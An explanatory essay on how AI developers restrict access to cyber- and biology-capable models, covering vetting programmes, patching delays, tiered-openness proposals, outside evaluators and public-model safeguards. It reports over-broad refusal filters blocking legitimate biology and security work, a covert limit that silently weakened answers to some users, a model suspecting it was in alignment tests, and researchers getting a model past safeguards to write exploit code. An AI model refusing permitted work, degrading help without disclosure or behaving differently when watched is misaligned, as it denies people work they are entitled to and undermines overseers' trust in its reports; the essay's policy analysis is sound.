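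But Sytsma's model of two competing economies also shows how a lead of 3 to 24 months could become permanent without any explosion in AI research. Better technology leads to wider use, and wider use supplies data and experience that improve the technology. Meanwhile, rivals copy the technology and catch up in using it. The gap grows if the product of the two reinforcing effects exceeds the product of the two catch-up rates. For example, if the technology gap closes at 15 percent a year and the gap in use at 20 percent, the threshold is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. Reinforcing effects of 0.2 each would give 0.04, which is above the threshold. Nobody has measured these effects for AI of this kind, so Sytsma had to try the whole range from zero to one for both.

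Scarce hardware does not necessarily let the follower catch up either. It slows the leader, but a leader that earns more can also buy more chips and data centres, and the follower may never be able to match its supply.

Some uses of a lead need no new factories. An AI that can break into computers could act over the internet as soon as it is ready, and Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as a place where a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They also expect that defence there could keep pace with attack, since AI can speed up both. That depends on defenders having models good enough to find and repair flaws before an attacker uses them.

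## The view that vetted users should come first

People who favour vetted access argue that giving everyone a model at once can leave most people less safe. They want vetted users to have the strongest capabilities first, and most of them want wider access later. If everybody got a new hacking ability on the same day, attackers could use it immediately, but defenders would still have to find the flaws in their software, write fixes, and install them on every machine. Defenders also have to protect every target, because an attacker needs only one weak one.

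They also object to blanket refusals. They argue that a developer that blocks security questions for all its customers weakens the defenders among them without stopping attackers who use a stolen model, an open-weight one, or one built by the government they work for.

### Lending the tool without the file

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. People can read, copy and share the file of weights, and they can also run it. A developer that publishes the file gives away both the information and the tool. A host can keep the file and let people use the model only in certain ways.

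Structured access combines rules on who may use a model, and for what, with barriers to altering or copying it. A developer can build the rules into the model or into the procedure for getting access. To prevent a model's use in medical diagnosis, for example, the developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want the model for diagnosis. The barriers stop users from escaping the rules by altering the model or training an imitation of it.

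Shevlane thought that withholding part of the information could not achieve the same result. Researchers at Microsoft had published a chatbot called DialoGPT but left out the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they were worried about offensive answers. Users could not run the model without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

In 2025 researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, applied this approach to computer security in a strategy they called differential access. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* explains that the strategy means promoting defenders' use of AI as well as limiting access to capabilities that could threaten national security.

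Limits on access depend on how dangerous the model is. A developer should let anyone use a model with modest hacking skills, and might pay start-ups to build defensive products with it. A stronger model should have tiers of access, with fuller access for users who pass stricter checks. Only a few defenders should get a model that would give an ordinary criminal the hacking abilities of a state. A water company without access to that model could still benefit if the operator used it to attack the company's network as a test and shared the results.

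When choosing which defenders get access, the developer considers how safely an organisation can handle the model and how many people depend on its work. Both favour the maker of an operating system over a small hospital. Repairing the operating system also protects the hospital, so this is sensible up to a point. But the hospital may also have old programs and a badly configured network, and nobody to look after them. The researchers who coined the term complained in Lawfare that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that most need it.

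### From a flaw to an installed repair

Suppose a vetted team uses a restricted model to check a program that thousands of hospitals run on their servers, and the model finds a flaw that would let an intruder read patient files. Somebody first has to confirm that the flaw is real. The team then reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who write a repair, called a patch, and publish a new version. Each hospital remains exposed until it has tested and installed that version.

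For the head start to protect a hospital, it has to be longer than all these steps together:

head start > time to confirm + time to patch + time to install

If confirming the flaw takes one week, writing the patch takes two and installing it takes eight, the hospital is protected after eleven weeks. That leaves ample time if attackers get an equally good model after six months. But if the maintainers are too busy to start on the patch for five months, a six-month head start is too short.

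Publishing the patch creates another danger, because attackers can compare the new version with the old one and see what changed. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes posting a fix for a web software library in August and finding probes for that exact flaw in a live server's logs minutes later. Madhavapeddy's AI agents could work out the attack from a rough idea of the flaw. Restricting the strongest model helps little at this stage, since a weaker one may be enough once somebody knows where to look. The hospital's safety then depends on how quickly it installs the patch.

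Patching has turned out to be the slow part. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's status report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 37,966 findings by early November, with only 217 marked as fixed, 15 of them since September.

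Those totals make the programme look worse than it is. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, calculated in September that fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches at that time, while its detailed ledger listed 202. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part. Repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products do not appear in the ledger.

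Organisations that repair their own code have done better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said the difference was largely because open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Early access helps organisations with paid staff make repairs, but for overworked volunteers it mostly adds to the list of flaws waiting to be fixed. The Opus figure also suggests that a good deal of defensive work does not need a restricted model.

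### The reasons Anthropic and OpenAI gave

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, Anthropic argued that AI was progressing so fast that other developers would soon have models like Mythos Preview. Some might be careless with them, it said, so defenders needed to use the time before then. The safeguards Anthropic wanted before a general release did not exist yet. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this is because attack and defence use the same skills, which makes it hard to build a filter that is both strong and precise.

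Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic worried most about Mythos's ability to build complete attacks, and less about its skill at finding flaws. This partly answers Schneier, who denied in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Anthropic's reasoning supports only a temporary restriction. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Once a rival has released one without safeguards, withholding Mythos does little to stop attackers and may hinder defenders. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, far more than the roughly 200 organisations in its programme.

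A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI proposed a different way of choosing who gets access in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The company argued that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and said it did not think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to verify identities, look for signs of intent and monitor use. It would use objective criteria and more automation so that its staff would not have to approve defenders one by one.

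This approach can admit many more people, but an identity check doesn't show what somebody will do. OpenAI therefore still needs to see how people use the model, and it warned that customers who don't want it to keep their data may get less access. Proof of identity also wasn't enough to get access to everything. OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer refusals for security work, to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

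### Two proposals that tie openness to risk

Both companies were deciding about models they hosted. Two proposals apply the same reasoning to published weights. Under them, a developer could publish a harmless model freely but would have to restrict a dangerous one.

Özcan and colleagues want models to be more open the safer they are shown to be. Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would set risk thresholds and describe how to test for them. A developer could then present a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about a model's safety to evidence. Most models could remain free to download. If a model exceeded the thresholds but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, just as UK Biobank restricts access to its medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they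 never get the weights.

Verified downloads are the weak part of this plan. They let a researcher study a model closely, but one careless or dishonest recipient could make the weights public, and nobody could recall them. A sandbox avoids this but limits what researchers can do. The proposal also depends on common standards, because a cautious developer achieves little if another publishes a similar model. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic warned its Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher on general tests, was free to download. General tests do not measure skill with weapons, so the comparison is better evidence of inconsistent standards than of equal danger.

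Toh and Jain propose three tiers and would have regulators run them, with independent evaluators certifying where each model belongs:

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Teaching and AI literacy | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2. Exploration | Research, development and business use | Registered users, with stricter checks for stronger models | Open or restricted |
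| 3. Frontier | The most capable and consequential systems | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | Not public |

Evaluators would assess a system's capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and safety record (S). Each assessment gives a tier, and the highest one counts:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A model sold to schools would therefore belong in Tier 3 if it had dangerous knowledge of biology, whatever its makers intended.

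Toh and Jain would keep Tier 3 weights private because a host that publishes them loses controls such as monitoring use and cutting off users. They add that a safety test applies only to the version tested. Other people can fine-tune a published model, merge it with another or build it into an agent, and nobody has to test the result.

The autonomy rule pushes any system towards Tier 3 if it works for long periods with authority to act on its own. This could include coding agents that anyone can buy in 2026. It is unclear how the line for Tier 3 should move over time. If it rises with the best models, last year's model becomes available to all simply because a better one exists, even if it is no safer than before. If it stays at a fixed level of danger, more and more models end up above it. Toh and Jain want tests of dangerous abilities to count most at this boundary, which suggests a fixed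 line. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never be safe to open, which would leave most of the world without them, and think this may be the safest course.

### Who may choose

Some people who accept that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release still object that Anthropic alone decided who could prepare for a new kind of attack. They say the company had no agreed criteria to follow and was accountable to nobody for the choice.

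Who counts as a "credible defender" depends on whose safety is at stake. An American company may think first of the firms that run infrastructure for its American customers, while someone in a smaller country might think first of their own government's cybersecurity agency. A developer that decides to help democratic governments defend themselves has to judge which governments qualify, what to do when rivals claim to govern the same country, and when an ally has stopped being democratic. Critics therefore want an outside body to set the criteria and an independent regulator to apply them, with public safety institutes entitled to examine the strongest models.

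Shevlane replied to an early version of this objection in 2022, arguing that a government can regulate how a host controls access, just as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Publishing weights leaves each person free to use a model, but it gives the public no say in how others use it. Nor does that freedom always help the weak. For example, an employee can't use surveillance software on the boss.

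This is a good answer to the claim that open weights automatically spread power. It is less useful to a hospital that Anthropic has not admitted, because the hospital wants the freedom to use the model. OpenAI's published criteria would help the hospital more, since an applicant could see what it had to prove, although OpenAI writes those criteria and can change them.

IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues for a larger government role, partly because the US government has classified intelligence about threats that developers can't see. A larger role would improve decisions about which defenders inside the United States get access. A foreign hospital would have less reason to welcome it, especially after Washington's order in June to cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's newest models.

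An independent body would answer the objection better than a company or a single government. In April, Anthropic suggested that such a body could take on this work "in the medium term", but in October it was still launching its expanded vetting programme itself. Until an independent body exists, a developer with a dangerous model can sell it to everyone, give it to nobody, or choose some users on its own authority. The critics are right that a company lacks the legitimacy to choose, but defenders would have been worse off if it had chosen nobody.

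### Restriction or repair

The Stimson Center essay objects that restricting models draws money and attention away from repairing software. It recommends spending more on getting patches written and installed, and suggests considering systems that recognise intruders by unusual behaviour even when nobody knows which flaw they used. These measures would also protect against attacks using a stolen model or one that a foreign company publishes.

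Supporters of vetted access can agree with nearly all of this, since their own argument fails if nobody installs the patches. Anthropic recommends measures that do not depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Its spending was less balanced, as it committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview but gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. The credits can also pay for writing patches, and many partners use the model that way. But maintainers who ask for fewer reports are short of people, and they cannot use the credits to pay wages.

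The Stimson essay is therefore persuasive about where money should go, but less so about access. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have had it while thousands of flaws were still unpatched, and no amount of new funding could have got them patched in time. Restricting access for a few months and spending more on repairs works better than doing either alone.

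Software is also the easiest case for both sides, because maintainers can write a patch in weeks and send it to millions of machines. If a model could help someone make a new pathogen, defenders might need years to develop and distribute vaccines. Giving them a head start of a few months would achieve little, so the case for letting them prepare first would justify keeping that ability from the public for much longer.

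## The access levels of the largest models in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their strongest released models on ordinary paid plans with full safeguards, and relax some safeguards for users they approve. In April, a defender could use Mythos Preview only if Anthropic had picked their organisation. By December, a freelance bug hunter could apply online for access to the model's successor, and Anthropic aimed to answer within two days.

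The developers' own staff, partners working with unreleased models, and outside testers still have more access than any customer can get. The table shows the access levels at the two companies. Work and Codex are OpenAI's agents for office tasks and software, and Daybreak is its vetting programme for cybersecurity.

| Level | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Free plan | No entry to the Cyber Verification Program | A small "Luna" model in chat; GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex |
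| Paid public version | Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in Work, Codex and the API |
| Security product with a model inside | Claude Security, running Mythos 5.2 | Codex Security Cloud, running Daybreak Blue models |
| Vetted defensive work | Defense Access: Mythos 5.2, for individuals and organisations | Daybreak Blue: fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models |
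| Vetted attack testing | Red Team Access: organisations only | Daybreak Red: fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Narrowest customer level | Specialized Access, reviewed with the US government | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval |
| Vetted biology | Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program | GPT-Rosalind and a special access programme |
| Outside testers | Include METR and the UK AI Security Institute | Include METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
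| Unreleased models | Staff and at least one partner | Staff |

Google's Gemini 4 is the other public model near the top. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares models from several companies, but not xAI or Meta. In that comparison, a version of Gemini 4 called Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 percent on a test of business workflows, and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 percent. Fable scored higher than Gemini on every other test for which Anthropic gave both scores.

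### Claude's paid plans and the Cyber Verification Program

Claude Pro subscribers need usage credits to run Mythos 5.2 or its public version, Fable 5.2. On the higher Max and Ultra plans, the two models together can use up to half of the weekly allowance, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Because the models share this limit, customers approved for Mythos get fewer refusals but no extra allowance.

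Before October, the Cyber Verification Program had one level and covered only models from the Opus and Sonnet families. Anthropic has since added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software.
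- Red Team Access adds penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission, and writing working exploits. Only organisations can apply, and each can enrol up to 75 people.
- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 people per organisation. Running a power grid does not qualify a company for this tier, because Anthropic considers Defense Access enough for most such operators.

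All three tiers include Mythos 5.2. Individual researchers can now get the model through Defense Access, though Anthropic still describes it as available to "a set of vetted organizations".

Anthropic had good reason to vet users of its other models too, because restricting only the Mythos models would have left comparable abilities open to everyone. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5 also did better than Mythos 5.1 at rediscovering known software flaws and at designing proteins.

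### What applicants have to show

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. It must also attest that its staff log in with a second proof of identity and that, at least every seven days, it replaces its API keys, the codes that let its software use the model. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login and stop accepting long-lived keys.

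For Red Team Access, the organisation must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its employees' devices and limits outgoing network traffic. It then has to show that it does this kind of work:

- A company's own testing team can offer professional certificates, published research or an edited test report, along with proof that the company has a security programme.
- A testing firm can point to an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw.
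- A small firm with neither can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, has at least two certified testers, publishes information about its services, and can document recent work.

These requirements favour people with a track record over people with money, although certificates and audits cost money. They would keep out a talented beginner who wanted to learn attack techniques.

Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but is taking longer because of high demand. It sets no target time for Specialized Access because it reviews each applicant in depth with the US government. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

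Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers so it can look for misuse. Software and people both review suspicious activity. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for their internal work. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support human review, so Anthropic admits only customers with an exemption on Bedrock.

Approval lets an organisation use Mythos on its own systems and, under the programme's rules, for independent research into other people's software. A security firm needs separate approval for each client service that uses Mythos. Its staff may run the model and give the client a finished report, but the client may not write prompts or see the model's raw answers. Anthropic has not begun approving products that let customers question the model directly. A small clinic could therefore pay an approved firm to test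 its network with Mythos, but the firm could not sell it a Mythos chatbot.

Every access tier has some limits. Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data at all tiers, and the biology safeguards still apply to users approved for security work.

### Separate routes for biologists and for software repair

In August, biologists and chemists had to work with Opus models because Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. At the time, Anthropic was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models. That programme is now the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers vetted researchers Mythos 5.2.

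One of OpenAI's routes for biologists is a special access programme for life science research. OpenAI considers an organisation's biosafety and security controls and its intended use before admitting it. Approved users get more detailed answers on subjects that could help either medicine or weapons, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse. Customers request an application through their account representative, which is easier for a drug company than for a lone researcher.

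University laboratories can also get access through a plan described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, which gives an approved laboratory up to 30 free business accounts for up to a year. The laboratory's members can use GPT-Rosalind, a model for life science research, if OpenAI also approves them for trusted access. Applications opened in October, only to laboratories at US universities. OpenAI offers another model, GPT-5.5 Rosalind Discovery, only on selected Enterprise plans.

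A developer can also share what a restricted model finds without giving customers control of the model. Anthropic did this in August when it put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026), a product that looks for flaws in a customer's software and suggests repairs. Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2.

The customer gets either a patch or a description of the flaw, and a person has to approve any patch before anyone applies it. The model refuses requests for attacks, such as stealing data, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. Codex Security Cloud similarly scans a customer's code with Daybreak Blue models and prepares fixes for review, but the customer needs separate approval from OpenAI to use those models for anything else.

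These products suit an organisation that mainly needs to fix flaws. They are less useful to a tester who has to prove that an attacker could exploit one, and Anthropic tells such testers to apply to the Cyber Verification Program.

### Who gets Astra in ChatGPT

Accounts of who could use GPT-6 Astra conflicted when OpenAI released it in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the model first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak and promised it to paying customers within days. OpenAI then said the rollout had reached the Plus plan, but Plus subscribers could not find the model in their usual chat window. Notebookcheck traced the confusion to ChatGPT's division into several products. Plus subscribers could use Astra in Work and Codex but needed a Pro plan to use it in Chat.

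OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November with a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It made both available in Work and Codex to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and to developers through the API, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) lists the same four plans.

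In Chat, OpenAI is introducing GPT-6.2 for quick answers and ordinary reasoning settings. The top setting, Pro, still uses the older GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The Pro setting comes with the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans but not with Plus. A Plus subscriber who opens Work can therefore use a newer Astra than a Pro subscriber gets from the top setting in Chat.

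People on the Free plan and on Go, a basic paid plan, get neither Astra nor Sol. OpenAI said in its October release notes that they would get GPT-6 Luna, but in early December its guide to ChatGPT models listed the older GPT-5.6 Luna instead. Both are small, fast models for everyday conversation, and free users have no fixed limit on ordinary text chats. They can also use the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex.

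Plans also differ in how much work they allow. OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna, depending on the tasks. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, Pro and Business Premium customers get their full allowance for GPT-6 Astra, while Plus and Business Standard customers get only limited use before they must buy credits. Credits do not give access to models that a plan excludes.

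Access can also depend on the user's location. In September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents powered by GPT-6 Astra that keep working between conversations. At launch, OpenAI offered them to Business Premium users and to Pro users outside the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. It released them with tighter safeguards and acknowledged that these would also restrict some legitimate security research.

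Daybreak Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several older models, but on GPT-6.2 Astra they face the same safeguards as any other customer. OpenAI reduces refusals on its newest models only for Daybreak Red, which covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Red members also get GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, but they need another approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

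Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. They must verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI disables passwords and ordinary email recovery on these accounts, so a member who loses every key may lose the account. OpenAI reserves Red for organisations but may make exceptions for some individuals.

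After approval, the lower safeguards apply only once an administrator has enabled Daybreak for particular employees or projects and the user has turned it on for a request. This helps a company keep the extra abilities away from staff who do not need them. To use GPT-6 Cyber through the API, an organisation must also connect from network addresses on an approved list.

A contract or purchase does not guarantee Daybreak approval, and approval does not include zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers. An organisation that already has zero data retention must set up a separate safety-processing system before using GPT-6 Cyber through the API. Members may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell access or build Daybreak into products for their customers.

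In August, OpenAI did not allow applicants who failed verification to try again or appeal. It also removed some individuals from Blue after finding a technical error in its own process, apologised, and told them to reapply if they met its current requirements. A defender who depended on Blue could therefore lose access without having done anything wrong.

In April OpenAI had argued against deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves. By December Anthropic was more open to individuals in one respect, because approved independent researchers could use its newest model with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, while OpenAI offered them this only on older models. Anthropic may not help defenders more overall, since OpenAI's standard safeguards may already allow much of what they need. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals for Blue members who use Astra.

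### Models that customers cannot buy

In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the company's research system ran on a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. At least one outside company was therefore doing important research with a model that was unavailable even to vetted customers.

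The proof does not show how far ahead of Mythos 5.2 that model was. Physical Superintelligence had built a system around the model, and a public model in the same system might also have found a proof, perhaps more slowly. A fair comparison would test both models on the same problems, with the same tools and computing budget.

OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, a measure of how much a model can help with AI research. That wording leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier.

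Neither company routinely publishes test scores for its current internal models or a full list of the partners using them. Outsiders can compare Fable with Mythos because Anthropic has announced both and published their results. But they can't use the length of the next release cycle to work out the gap between Mythos and an unannounced model, because Anthropic may still be training that model or may have finished it months ago.

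### Versions for governments

Governments can get versions designed for their own work. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a group of models for US national security agencies, which it said would refuse less often than the public versions when handling classified information. This does not show that the underlying models are more capable.

Some government versions lack features that commercial ones have. OpenAI offers ChatGPT workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security approval scheme for cloud services. In October, those workspaces could not start a task automatically when an email arrived, although Plus subscribers could set this up. Agencies accept such limits to get tighter control over their data.

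Government testing teams can also apply to the Cyber Verification Program. They have to name the team and its leader, confirm that each test has permission in advance, and show evidence of their skill, much as a company would. The US government helps Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access. In August, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was also working with US government partners to extend Mythos to organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

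### What outside testers can see

In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

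That month, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

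In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. The agreed scope matters as much as the right to publish, because assessors cannot report on models or records they never see.

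The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it found that the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so testers may need records of how the developer's staff use the model as well as early access to it.

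## What the public versions refuse to do

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos run on the same weights, so Fable, the public version, is weaker only where its safeguards activate. Fable rarely refuses outright. When it detects a restricted subject, an older model usually answers instead.

### How Fable hands a request to another model

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that checked for three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. If a classifier detected one, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable and the customer saw a notice. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus, itself a strong model, was far better than a refusal.

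Anthropic made the filters broad on purpose. A classifier cannot easily distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone making a weapon, because both may need to grow the same pathogen. Anthropic therefore blocked many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards. Someone who gets only slightly past the filter usually reaches harmless material.

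Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

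The filters changed several times over the summer:

| Date in 2026 | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June (Fable 5) | Most requests go to Opus 4.8 | Attack work and the search for software flaws go to Opus 4.8 |
| 1 July (Fable 5 restored) | As before | A new classifier also flags more routine coding and debugging |
| 7 August | About 85 percent fewer fallbacks in biology; virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5 | As before |
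| 1 September (Fable 5.1) | Professional research and development still goes to Opus models | Fable may look for flaws in source code; penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs still go to Opus models |

After the August change, patients could ask Fable what their blood tests meant, and doctors got more help with clinical work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that after the September change, people using its coding tool would see about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters.

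The stricter July filter probably added little safety. Anthropic introduced it after Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Their report led to the US government's order cutting off foreign users. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5. The new filter blocked the researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming more often, and anyone who wanted the blocked help could get it from a weaker model.

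### What the 95 percent figure leaves out

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 percent of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos 5.

The figure combines people with very different jobs. Suppose 1,000 people each use Fable ten times, and 20 of them are biologists who trigger a fallback in every session. If nobody else triggers one, the filters interrupt 200 of 10,000 sessions. Anthropic could truthfully report that 98 percent of sessions ran without interruption, even though none of the biologists' sessions did. If the biologists gave up and went back to using Opus directly, the percentage would rise because their sessions would no longer count.

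How much a biologist loses also depends on how much worse the substitute is. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80 percent of the time. The company's protein designers sped up parts of drug design roughly tenfold with Mythos 5, though some of that speedup might have been possible with Opus. Anthropic ran these trials itself and had an interest in the outcome, but they suggest that working biologists who had only the public version were missing a substantial advantage.

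Anthropic tested Fable on security work with the fallback turned off, so a blocked request got no answer. In that test, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on attack tasks. The same classifiers would have applied to criminals and to penetration testers with a client's written permission.

### Where Fable 5.2 matches Mythos 5.2

Anthropic published scores for both of its November models on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whether an AI agent can carry out scientific research tasks. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. The difference is too small to matter much, since Anthropic reported a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model when it ran this test on the previous generation.

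The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test that Anthropic ran in September. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. Fable's score includes some work by an Opus model, which finished the tasks that the safeguards interrupted.

Tasks sometimes failed despite the fallback. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs, Fable 5.1 scored zero whenever its safeguards intervened. Its overall score was still higher than Opus 5's, so interruptions cannot have been very common. But a customer who leaves an agent working overnight could find in the morning that a filter had stopped it.

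Anthropic published scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2 on three tests. One is CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. Mythos scored 89.6 percent on the second, which involves rediscovering known software flaws, and 85.1 percent on the third, which involves designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target.

Opus 5.5 came fairly close on the last two, with 81.3 and 82.6 percent, but Anthropic had turned its safeguards off for those tests. Ordinary customers use it with the safeguards on, so the published scores don't show how well any public Claude model does this work. A protein designer might get only slightly worse results with Opus, or might find that its filters block the project too.

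### The limit that users could not see

Customers saw a notice whenever one of these filters sent a request to Opus. Fable 5 also launched with a limit that gave no notice. The model was designed to give weaker help with developing frontier language models, including on subjects such as the software for training a model across many computers and the design of AI chips. Anthropic disclosed the limit in Fable 5's 319-page system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests.

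Fable did not pass these requests to Opus. According to the system card passage quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic could make the answers less effective by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal calculations, or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, nearly all of it from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. It was worried that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and it did not want to help the companies most willing to break those terms.

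Anthropic disclosed the limit in the system card, but users could not tell when it had weakened a particular answer. An engineer who got poor advice on training software would not have known whether Fable could do no better or Anthropic had made the advice worse. Researchers comparing Fable with other models would have had the same problem.

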